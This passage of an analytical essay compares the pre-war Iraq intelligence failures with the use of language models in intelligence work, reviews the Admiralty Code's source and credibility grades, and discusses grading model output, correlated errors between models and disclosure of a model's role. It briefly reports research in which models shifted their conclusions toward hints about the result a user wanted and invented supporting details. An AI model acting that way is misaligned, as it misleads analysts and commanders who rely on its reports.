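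The agencies also had little time. Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks. Such a paper normally takes several months, including at least one for review. The agencies held a single marathon session to settle their differences, and a specialist committee on nuclear intelligence did not meet to discuss the tubes. Officials then removed phrases such as “we assess” while trying to bring the summary into line with a separate public paper. A warning that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War was left on page 13.

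The commission nevertheless concluded that haste had not substantially affected the judgments. This is plausible because Curveball's reports and the argument over the tubes were already more than a year old. Haste probably did more damage to the wording and to the last chance of finding the errors.

### Does the comparison hold for a language model?

All these weaknesses have a counterpart in work that uses language models.

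| Before the war | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Readers could not tell who or what a source was. | A summary cites “reporting” without showing which sentences came from documents and which the model added. |
| One claim returned through several services. | A model's invention enters a database, and a search later retrieves it as evidence. |
| Analysts built on earlier judgments and dropped the doubts. | A model summarises another model's summary, and “may have” becomes “has”. |
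| The fabrication notice was not attached to the report. | Someone corrects the original answer, but the briefings that copied it stay the same. |
| The agencies had three weeks to write the estimate. | A model produces a finished-looking draft in minutes, and the deadline leaves no time to check it. |

The comparison is weaker for investigating the source. Curveball's story collapsed largely because officers could investigate his past and motives. He had former supervisors, relatives and travel records. He also had a possible motive, since the CIA thought he wanted permanent asylum, and the group chief had already noticed that he reported less after he got the right to stay. A model's invention has no personal history or motive for officers to investigate.

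Other checks test the claim itself, so they would work equally well whether it came from a person or a machine. The wall in the satellite picture contradicted Curveball's story. Anyone could have checked the day of the week given in the Niger papers or measured the Iraqi rocket. These checks were also available before the war, while most of the research into Curveball's past came after it.

Records of a model's work can be easier to obtain than records of an informant's interviews. On 24 January 2003 the CIA asked for transcripts of the Germans' interviews with Curveball within three days, but on 27 January its officers abroad were still trying to get them. An organisation that runs its own model can store every question, document and answer automatically, without needing a foreign service to release them. Agencies also keep descriptions of informants vague to protect them, but they have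 much less reason to conceal which model wrote a sentence. These advantages don't help if nobody keeps the log, as seems to have happened with the Copilot result in Birmingham.

Investigators can also ask the model the same question again. A different answer is a good reason for suspicion, but the same answer is only weak support because the model may repeat its mistake, much as Curveball did over almost 100 reports.

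An analyst's question can also bias the answer. Before the war, collectors often worked from requests designed to confirm what analysts already believed, and some dismissed sources who said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. An analyst who asks a model which nuclear parts a ship is carrying makes a similar mistake by assuming that there are some on board, and the model has no firsthand knowledge with which to correct the assumption.

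The analysts trusted Curveball because his descriptions were detailed and technically accurate. But the parts of his story that they could confirm came from published literature, or from pictures of places that may not have been secret. Detail and technical accuracy would be even worse reasons to trust a model, because it has learned from an enormous amount of published text and can easily surround one invented claim with many true, checkable statements. Confirming those statements would make an analyst more confident without testing the invented one.

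### Would better checks have changed the answer?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq failure for the US government, doubted that better methods would have led to the truth. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he accepted that analysts had made serious errors and expressed too much certainty, but argued that good analysis would have produced less certain judgments, not fundamentally different ones. Iraq had used chemical weapons and hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, and it had obstructed inspectors ever since. Jervis thought that, at several points, the wrong conclusion explained the available information better than the right one. People tend to assume that a wrong answer must come from bad reasoning, and he thought this made the inquiries too harsh.

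The WMD Commission agreed with part of this. It did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq had kept some weapons, and it doubted that more imaginative analysis would have led them to the right answer. Probably only six or seven senior Iraqis knew that Saddam had halted his programmes. But the commission thought that the agencies “could and should have come much closer” to the truth.

One way to test Jervis's argument is to remove the bad evidence, and for biological weapons he looks right. The official who had called the December meeting thought that without Curveball there was one other human source “but not much more”. The agencies would probably have gone back to their earlier view that Iraq could have such weapons, which is a less certain version of the same suspicion.

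The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons. The CIA and DIA told the commission that without the tubes, they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, and the evidence available at the time indicated that the tubes were for rockets. The Department of Energy assessed the tubes correctly but still thought that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of the Niger story. The commission found the department's reasoning flawed, and one of the department's analysts later admitted that it had not wanted to contradict the claim of rebuilding before a war.

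Chemical weapons fall between the two. Analysts were already moving towards a milder view when Curveball's reports changed their minds. When several false claims support one another, removing all of them can have a much larger effect than examining each one separately would suggest. Jervis's conclusion is more convincing for each kind of weapon taken separately than for the estimate as a whole.

Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, puts more of the blame on politics, arguing that pressure from policymakers led the agencies to recast their worst-case scenarios (Rovner 2012). In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Jervis replied that the CIA had resisted pressure to link Saddam to terrorism and had predicted a difficult occupation, so it was hard to see why it would give way only on weapons. This point is good but not decisive, since analysts may resist pressure where they disagree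 with policymakers and barely notice it where they already agree.

The commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment because of political pressure, though some CIA weapons analysts said their managers rewarded the consensus view. In the last weeks before the war, UN inspectors searched Iraq and found no weapons programmes, yet neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates. On this point Jervis came fairly close to Rovner, suggesting that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and had largely stopped doing serious work on the question.

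Another objection is that the estimate may not have mattered much. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the blog The Duck of Minerva, quotes an account in which neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read all of it at the time. The campaign to win public support had also begun before the agencies wrote the estimate. Jervis himself thought any honest reading of the intelligence was unlikely to have stopped the war.

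Checking a model's output will have the same limited effect wherever people have already made up their minds, as West Midlands Police largely had. It can do more where a decision depends on a single report, as the decision to board the Chinese ship apparently did.

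## What do reliability grades measure, and do graders agree?

The Admiralty Code grades the source and the item of information separately, with a letter from A to F for the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the item. The American agencies combined these two judgments when they called Curveball credible.

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the Admiralty wanted uniform grades so that it could compare reports of the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. NATO uses the same scale, though the wording has changed slightly over the years. The definitions below follow *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024), which takes them from military manuals.

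| Source | Label | Grounds for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt that the source is authentic, trustworthy and competent, and a perfect record |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts, and a record that is right most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubts, but some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts, but some valid information in the past |
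| E | Unreliable | A source that lacks these qualities and has a record of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgment |

| Item | Label | Grounds for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it, and it fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but it fits other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, and it agrees with some of the other information |
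| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed but possible, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgment |

The manuals tell officers to judge the letter and the number independently. *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, from The OSINTion's newsletter for open-source investigators, gives a good reason. A reliable person with no access to the facts can be sincerely wrong, and someone with excellent access and a motive to deceive can mislead in precise detail.

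### Three reports about one plant

Suppose an officer has three reports about the plant that received the vacuum pumps. In the first, the freight clerk says that fourteen crates have arrived. The clerk has supplied shipping details for three years and got a few of them wrong. Customs records show that the plant bought pumps that month, but no second source has mentioned the delivery. The report gets B2. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by pangearesearch, explains that B2 means the source has a strong record, the item fits other reporting, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

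The second report is an unsigned email saying that the plant's manager has met a foreign buyer. Nobody knows who sent it, and the agency has no other information about the manager, so the report gets F6.

In the third, a trader who has twice sold the agency invented stories says that six lorries left the plant on Tuesday afternoon. A satellite photograph from that afternoon, which the trader could not have seen, shows six lorries leaving. The item is graded E1, which looks odd but is possible because an unreliable source sometimes tells the truth, and the photograph supports the item regardless of who reported it.

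An E means the source has a bad record, and a 5 means other information contradicts the item, so an officer needs evidence to give either. F and 6 mean the officer has no such evidence, so the email's F6 is not a worse grade than E5. The US Army's manual, as Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces it, says an F source "may or may not be reliable". Every new informant starts at F, so a service that treated F as the lowest grade would reject all its new sources.

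The code gives the same grade, E, to a liar and to an honest source who is often wrong. Icard has proposed a three-by-three table that separates them, classing the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. A false report is misinformation if the source is honest and an "objective lie" if the source is dishonest. A true report from a dishonest source is a "subjective lie". The distinction is useful for deciding whether to keep using an informant. But an officer has to know whether a report is true before choosing its cell, so the table is better for sorting old reports than for grading new ones. Icard also ranks an honest falsehood above a dishonest truth, while a commander who has to act on the report would want the opposite order.

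### Do officers make two judgments or one?

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the grades that American intelligence officers gave to reports during field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports had grades, according to Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. In Icard's counts for the rest, 608 of the 695 pairs of grades, or 87 per cent, were A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6, and 518 were B2. Officers left more than half of the 36 possible pairs unused. Every F came with a 6. No E source received a number from 1 to 4, so no case like the trader's lorries appeared.

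Many officers seem to have made one judgment and used it for both the letter and the number. Officers who judged the two separately would still produce many matching pairs, because good sources are right more often than bad ones. The exercises may also have included few surprising reports. But neither point easily explains why mixed grades were so rare.

Irwin and Mandel suggested in 2019 that B2 may also be popular because it is a comfortable choice for the grader, presenting the item as valuable and the source as trustworthy without sounding overconfident. If they are right, some B2 grades reflect the officer's caution more than the source's reliability.

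In a later study, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's solution. The officers differed from it about 15 per cent of the time on reliability and 49 per cent on credibility. A flow diagram of simple questions did not improve their grading. Credibility is probably harder to grade because the officer has to compare the item with everything else known about the subject. The school's solution was only the instructors' opinion, so these figures measure agreement with the instructors, not whether the grades were right.

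### What a grade means to its reader

Even a carefully chosen grade is of little use if its reader understands it differently from the person who assigned it. Samet tested this with 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and they had one report naming each camp, with grades such as A3 for the first and C1 for the second. Across 100 such pairs, the captains chose the report with the better credibility grade 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

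The captains also estimated the chance that a report with each pair of grades would turn out to be true. These are their average answers for nine of the 25 pairs:

| Item | A source | C source | E source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, confirmed | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3, possibly true | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5, improbable | 38% | 25% | 14% |

Lowering the credibility grade by one step reduced the estimate about as much as lowering the reliability grade by two. The source's reliability still affected the estimate considerably for confirmed items, although independent confirmation should make the first source's record much less important.

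The captains largely agreed on the order of the 25 pairs but not on the probabilities. When they saw only the label "fairly reliable" or only "possibly true", their estimates ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. The average estimate for a "completely reliable" source was 86 per cent, and at least one captain expected such a source to be wrong about a third of the time. A reader can therefore be fairly sure that the grader thought better of a B2 report than of a C3 report, but cannot tell how much better.

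These results probably overstate how well officers in general would do, because Samet excluded another 12 officers who completed both sessions but gave some incoherent answers.

In another task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted one of the two grades, and estimated the missing grade from the other. Ten of the 37 treated the remaining grade as uninformative, which fits the manual's instruction to keep the scales independent. The other 27 expected the grades to match. They thought an F source was more than twice as likely to come with a 5 as with a 1, so they treated "cannot be judged" as close to "bad". Icard describes later experiments in which professionals placed F and 6 between the favourable and unfavourable grades, which is nearer to the official meaning.

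Researchers funded by Canada's defence department have since tested 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six pairs of grades without any report. For each pair, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy an item with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

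Both grades mattered, about equally on most questions. Analysts rated E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but showed no clear preference between A3 and C1. The public showed no clear preference in either case. Samet's captains had relied mainly on credibility, perhaps because they were judging a concrete threat to a camp. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts put more weight on the source.

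The analysts and the public gave similar answers, although 62 per cent of the analysts already knew the scales and only 13 per cent of the public did. This suggests that training may not solve the problem, but analysts do not necessarily grade sources regularly.

The researchers asked several of the questions twice to see how steady the answers were. In both groups, answers changed least for moderately mismatched grades such as A3. Among the analysts, they changed most when the two grades matched, as in A1. These results did not support an earlier finding, reported by Mandel, Irwin and colleagues in 2023, that analysts' judgments were steadier when the grades matched than when they conflicted, as in A5.

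Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring method. People place A1 near 100 and E5 near 0, and the 2023 method tended to give smaller errors to answers near the ends of the scale. The newer method has a mild bias in the opposite direction. When the researchers applied it to the 2023 data, the advantage for matching grades disappeared. They also compared C3, a matching pair with middling scores, with the conflicting pairs A5 and E1. Ratings of C3 were significantly more consistent than ratings of E1, but not significantly more consistent than ratings of A5, so it is still unclear whether conflicting grades make readers less consistent.

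### Vague words and familiar stories

The code has no probabilities, and its words can be interpreted in very different ways. Icard cites a test by Johnson in which people gave "improbable" an average probability of 17 per cent, with individual answers from 0 to 70 per cent. The definitions also overlap. An officer with a plausible report on a completely new subject could grade it 4 (doubtful) because there is no other information, or 6 (truth cannot be judged) because there is no basis for judging it.

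The top grade has a different problem. Grades 2 to 5 mostly describe how well an item fits what is known, but a 1 also requires confirmation. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other's highly improbable story, which fits the labels for both 1 and 5.

A single letter grade also has to cover honesty, competence and access, which can vary independently. The freight clerk may be very reliable on crates but not on uranium, yet a B earned by counting crates will look the same on a report about enrichment. A favourable grade for the MI6 informant behind Britain's 45-minute claim would have accurately reflected his record on other subjects but misled readers about that report.

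The most serious weakness is that the credibility scale gives better grades to items that fit what the agency already believes. An officer applying the definitions correctly would have given a 5 to an Iraqi who said in 2002 that there were no germ weapons, because the claim contradicted nearly everything on file, but could have given a 2 to a liar with a conventional story. The same bias favours machine-written claims, since the false claims a model generates usually fit the documents it has been given.

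Comparing new reports with old ones is still sensible, since most reports that contradict good evidence are wrong. But the comparison can mislead when the old evidence is poor or all came from one source, and readers can't tell from the number whether either is true.

### A prompt for the officer, or a measurement for the reader?

Someone who uses the code every day could reply that the two-character grade is a prompt to ask who the source is, how the source could know and whether anything else supports the item. On this view, the grade does not measure anything, so there is no reason to expect two officers to give the same one. Icard wants to change the procedure but still thinks reliability and credibility are the right things to ask about. The OSINTion warns that using reliability as a stand-in for accuracy creates blind spots in both directions, and having to write down two grades at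 least reminds an officer of the difference.

This is a good argument for having officers assign grades, since an officer who must choose a letter for the trader has a reason to look up the trader's record. It is a weaker argument for using the grade to inform other people, because a reader in another building receives only "B2" and none of the thinking behind it.

The scrutiny may not happen either. *In OSINT, All Sources Aren't Created Equal* (Carr, 2013) quotes Joseph and Corkill's concern that officers evaluate information in "a cursory fashion involving limited intellectual rigour". The missing grades and the many B2s in the 1968 exercises fit that concern. A short reason beside the grade would make a cursory judgment easier to spot. For the clerk, it might read: "Three years of shipping reports, a few errors; fits customs records; no second source for the delivery."

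### Replacing the letters with numbers

Samet wanted to replace the pair of grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. An officer would estimate it from the source's record, other reports and the situation. Agencies would keep a separate record of each source's reliability, perhaps with different scores for different subjects, so that a clerk who knows about crates but not uranium could be scored separately on each.

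Numerical probabilities would also let an agency check its graders. If an officer gives 100 reports a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 of them should turn out to be true. To run the same check on "probably true", the agency would first have to decide what the phrase means. But either check requires the agency to find out which reports were true, and for many secret reports it never does. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, thought that people would also need training and motivation to express their uncertainty in numbers.

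The captains' answers suggest that using numbers would not make officers agree about the evidence, but would make their disagreement visible. A reader who sees only "60 per cent" also cannot tell whether a good source has reported something surprising or a poor source has reported something likely, and should ask different follow-up questions in each case.

Some proposals combine the source and the item by Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the pumps went to the plant. If they did, there is an 80 per cent chance that the clerk would report it. If they did not, there is a 10 per cent chance that the clerk would report it anyway. After the clerk's report, the probability is:

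(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24, or about 67 per cent.

If the chance of a false report were 40 per cent instead of 10, the answer would be only 33 per cent. The calculation therefore requires two rates, how often the clerk reports real deliveries and how often the clerk reports deliveries that never happened. A single reliability letter mixes the two. Few agencies are likely to have good figures for either, so the exact result would depend heavily on guesses.

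*Multidimensional Approach to Reliability Evaluation of Information Sources* describes another method, which Shafer introduced in 1976. If a source is reliable to degree 0.7, the analyst assigns 0.7 to the source's claim and leaves the other 0.3 uncommitted among all the possibilities, including that claim. Doubt about the source then does not count as evidence that the claim is false. This suits an F source, because a report with a reliability of zero does not change the analyst's assessment. But a known liar might also get zero, so the number would not distinguish E from F.

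### Putting credibility first

Icard's formal logic keeps the letters and numbers but uses the source's letter to adjust the item's number. The officer first grades the item against the available evidence. An A source then improves that grade by three places, a B by two and a C by one, while a D worsens it by one and an E by two. The final grade stays between 1 and 5.

In Icard's example, a source in a hostile country says that the country is building eight nuclear submarines. The officer considers two pieces of evidence, a delivery of eight submarine hulls and a decision to buy new nuclear reactors. If both are true, the message starts at 1. If only the delivery is true, it starts at 2. If only the decision is true, the officer is undecided, and it starts at 3. If neither is true, the officer has no basis for judging the message, and it starts at 6. A message that starts at 2 then drops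 to 4 if the source is graded E, or rises to 1 if the source is graded C.

Two officers who start with the same letter and number will always get the same result, which is an improvement on Samet's captains. They can still disagree about the starting grades, and Icard chose the step sizes without measuring them. In this system, the difference between an A and a B counts as much as a full credibility grade. For the captains it counted about half as much, so the logic gives the source more influence than they did, even though it is meant to put credibility first.

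The rules could also make the meaning of a 1 less clear. An A source would raise a "doubtfully true" item three places, to the top grade, even if no one had confirmed it. Readers would then have to look elsewhere to find out whether there was a second source, which is often the first thing they need to know when a decision depends on one report.

### Adding graders

Agencies could also keep the scale and combine grades from several people. Irwin and Mandel have suggested combining judgments in this way, and have drawn up questions for analysts to ask routinely when they evaluate information. Some evidence for combining judgments comes from finished products. When trained raters scored hypothetical reports against tradecraft standards, their individual scores were unreliable, but the reliability of group averages was good to excellent. The researchers recommended at least three raters for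 each product.

Averaging officers' grades works best when their errors differ, such as when one officer habitually gives everything a B2. It helps much less when they all make the same mistake. Three officers grading reports on Iraq in 2002 could have made the same mistake, because they would probably have compared the reports with the same files.

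## Can a language model be graded as a source?

An officer who gives the freight clerk a grade of B is judging someone who could have seen the crates, whereas a language model had no way to see them. If the model's draft states that fourteen crates arrived, the statement may come from the clerk's report, from the model's training data, or from no source. Anyone grading the draft has to decide first what the grade would describe.

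### Source, instrument or delegate

One answer is that a model can be graded on its record, like an informant. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) comes close to this view. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from CETaS, the security research centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. In the accompanying foreword, Madeleine Alessandri, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, and Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, wrote that questions of source validation apply to AI systems just as much as to traditional sources. A service that took this literally would keep a file on each model and revise the model's reliability letter as its reports turned out true or false.

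Other people compare the model to an instrument, such as a radar set or a laboratory test. On this view, testers measure how often the model is wrong, and the documents fed into it keep their own grades. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that a model meets the American standards for objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. That sounds more like testing equipment than assessing a witness. SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint study by an American and an Australian think tank, mentions practitioners who see AI as just another software tool, but disagrees with them.

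In *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in September 2026, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin starts from the idea that all intelligence work is delegation. Officials cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings or watch an enemy's missiles themselves, so they delegate the observing and interpreting to an intelligence service. An analyst who then gives part of that work to a model is delegating it again, perhaps without the official's knowledge.

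*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, as well as clear roles and some way for the parties to establish trust. A model can take over the task, but nobody can discipline it or question it before a committee about its motives, so a named analyst has to remain accountable.

CIA officials describe their plans in similar terms. GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* reports that Lakshmi Raman, the agency's chief AI officer, said AI can speed up processing but people still take on the risk and make the decisions. *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows* describes Michael Ellis's plan for AI assistants, under which human officers would keep the final judgment. The CIA report that Semafor described as written without human involvement fits poorly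 with these plans. Somebody can sign such a report afterwards, but a signature doesn't show that the person checked it.

The three views are useful for different things. Naming an analyst establishes who is responsible for the invented supplier in Hamburg, but it doesn't help the analyst notice the invention. A reader can use an error rate to estimate how many such inventions to expect, but not to find the sentences that contain them. The most useful question about an informant is whether he was in a position to know, and it has no good answer for a model, which has access only to what people have put into it.

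### What a model's record is worth

A letter grade is useful only if a source's past reliability helps predict the reliability of its next report. It usually does for the clerk, who understands crates about as well this month as last month. A model's reliability can change a great deal with a small change in the material.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Checking a claim against its source is a very similar task. Kohli took 1,000 pairs from each of two collections and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority choice of 100 people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 68 per cent right on one collection, where it ranked third of the nine models, and 84 per cent on the other, where it ranked first. The scores were low partly because people disagreed about many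 of the pairs, but a single letter grade for the model would not have shown the 16-point gap between the two collections on the same kind of task.

The analyst's wording can also change the result. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created artificial data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so they knew the true effect of the mergers. They had 14 models analyse the data, sometimes with neutral instructions and sometimes with hints about the result the user wanted. The hints shifted the models' conclusions even though the data stayed the same. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions often shifted most. Testers who used only neutral instructions would therefore have given their best grades to some of the most easily swayed models.

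A record also has to belong to one model, but providers often update a model without changing its name. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Nobody had logged the exact versions, and Ding could not recover them. Ding then repeated part of the test with a recorded version and found the same main pattern. An intelligence service that filed a year's results under a product name could likewise end up grading several models as one.

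The scoring can also be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 providers and found that an early marking program had misstated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points because it handled long answers badly. An error that large could easily move a model up or down a letter grade.

Rare cases are the hardest to test. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries weapons parts. A program that never flagged a ship would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and would miss every one of those shipments. A test on 10,000 ships chosen at random would include about one real case, far too few to show what share the model catches. Testers can add old cases or invent new ones, but a smuggler's next method may not resemble either.

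### Should every model start at F?

F may seem like the right grade for a model because its record is so hard to interpret. New informants start at F, and the grade would stop readers from thinking a well-written draft is more reliable than it is.

An F on every output would not help a reader tell one output from another. The sentence about fourteen crates, which the model copied correctly from the clerk's report, would get the same letter as the sentence about Hamburg. Some readers would distrust both, as most of Samet's captains probably would have. Others would get used to the letter and stop noticing it. A permanent F would also apply to models in general, whereas an informant can earn a better grade over time. It would be wrong for a model that somebody had tested properly on the task, because the test would provide some basis for judging it.

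The opposite mistake is to give the whole draft the clerk's B. A B on the Hamburg sentence would attribute the model's invention to the clerk. F makes the most sense for that sentence, because nobody can find a source document for it.

### Why agreement between models is weak corroboration

An analyst who doubts a model's answer can ask the same model again or ask a different one. A matching answer from the same model is weak corroboration, because both runs share the same training and usually the same documents.

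In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on about three-quarters of the difficult science questions. That answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those questions. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so this figure should not be applied to them. The comparison with a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, is more informative. The larger model repeated its answers more often but was no more accurate. A smaller check on three newer Claude models suggested a similar pattern. However, agreement between runs correlated weakly with accuracy in every comparison, so repeated runs may still help to identify doubtful answers.

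Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

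One pair of models in that study, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. An analyst who consulted both would have counted two sources, although their answers may have had a common origin, as some of the foreign reports about Iraq did.

More recent tests have found the same thing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, fewer than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

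Kohli calculated how many independent votes the nine models were really worth. If k models have errors with an average correlation of φ, the formula is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the first collection of sentences the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators on the same sentences was 5.8. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right about 90.9 per cent of those, compared with 72 per cent overall for the best single model. Unanimous answers were therefore more likely to be right, but nine independent voters of the same ability would almost never have all been wrong together.

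Even a large group of models can share a blind spot. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or about 5 per cent. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, one would expect about 2 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent, and the models may have given many different wrong answers. When models had to write their own answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, they all failed on the same 12.7 per cent. Intelligence questions rarely come with a list of answers, so the written-answer test is probably the closer comparison.

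### One ship in 10,000

The effect of shared errors is easiest to see in an invented example with a million ships, of which 100 carry weapons parts. A model reads the cargo manifests. It flags 95 per cent of the ships that carry weapons parts and 0.5 per cent of the others, which would be an impressive performance. It flags 95 guilty ships and about 5,000 innocent ones, so the chance that any flagged ship really carries weapons parts is:

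95 / (95 + 5,000) = about 1.9 per cent

Suppose an analyst runs the same model again on every flagged ship, and the second run repeats 95 per cent of the correct flags and 60 per cent of the false ones. The false flags recur because the same odd abbreviation on a manifest causes the same mistake both times. The chance that a repeated flag is correct rises only to 2.9 per cent. An independent check with the original error rates, such as a cargo inspection in port, would raise it to 78 per cent.

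| Flagged by | Guilty ships | Innocent ships | Chance that the cargo is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, once | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| The same model, twice | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| The model and an independent check | 90 | 25 | 78% |

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, makes it possible to replace the invented 60 per cent with a measurement. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim at this rate:

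p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. With two error rates of 0.005 it is 0.000025, or one innocent ship in 40,000. The second term is the overlap from shared causes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their written answers. Two ship-screening models with that correlation would both flag about 1,270 innocent ships, and a ship flagged by both would have a 6.6 per cent chance of carrying weapons parts. Models may share more or fewer errors on manifests than on simple claims, but even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the 78 per cent to about 55.

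In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing a model from another family (one built by a different developer) did not help much. With one method of reading judgments from the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for models from one family. An analyst would therefore do better to use a check that can fail only for other reasons, such as a photograph of the cargo or a call to the manufacturer.

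Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, both are wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. An analyst could ask in separate queries whether a manifest lists nuclear parts and whether it lists only ordinary goods. A yes to both would be a clear warning, but consistent answers would be only weak evidence that the model had read the manifest correctly.

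The meaning of a flag also depends on what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose an informant's report had already raised the chance of weapons parts on one particular ship to one in ten. A single flag from the same model would then raise it to about 95 per cent, provided the model had not also read the report. The flag now justifies a very different response, even though the model and its error rates have not changed. A commander could not tell from a letter grade for the model which of these situations applied.

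### Three grades for one sentence

A service could adapt the Admiralty Code by grading the document, the model and the claim separately. The document would keep the grade that the collecting agency gave it, regardless of how well the model summarised it. The model would have a measured error rate for the task it performed, listed with the model version and the date and size of the test. A named analyst would then compare each important claim with the passage it came from and give the claim a credibility number from 1 to 6.

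For a draft about the pumps, the grades might look like this:

| Sentence in the draft | Document | Model on this task | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen crates of pumps reached the plant. | Clerk's report, B2 | Summarising shipping reports: 6 errors in 400 sentences | 2. It matches the passage and fits customs records. |
| A Hamburg company supplied them. | None found | The same | 6. Leave it out unless a document turns up. |
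| The plant enriches uranium. | Clerk's report, B2, with no mention of uranium | Not tested | No number. This is an inference, and a specialist should assess it. |

A reader should not combine the columns into one score, because neither the clerk's good record nor the model's low error rate makes the Hamburg sentence more credible. The count in the third column is more useful than a letter because it shows how much testing was done. Six errors in 400 is 1.5 per cent, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be between about 0.5 and 3 per cent.

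More grades mean more work, and the officers in the 1968 exercises left more than half of their reports ungraded. Software could copy the document's grade and the test result automatically, leaving the analyst to judge only the claim. A busy analyst could also grade only the sentences on which a decision depends. Testing would take more work, because somebody has to build a set of realistic examples with known answers and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

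The third column will often read "not tested" for unusual tasks. Few services, for example, will be able to test a model on hundreds of manifests from ships known to have carried nuclear components. A commander who sees "not tested" beside a claim about a ship's cargo has good reason to ask for the manifest and a specialist before sending anyone to board the ship.

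## What must an analyst disclose about a model's part in a report?

A commander who does not know that a model helped write a report has no special reason to ask for the manifest behind it. US intelligence agencies have detailed rules on what analysts must tell readers about their sources, and some of those rules have dealt with AI since December 2024. But most of the rules are meant for finished products, and they are loosest for the fast reports that commanders act on.

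### From the reform law to the analytic standards

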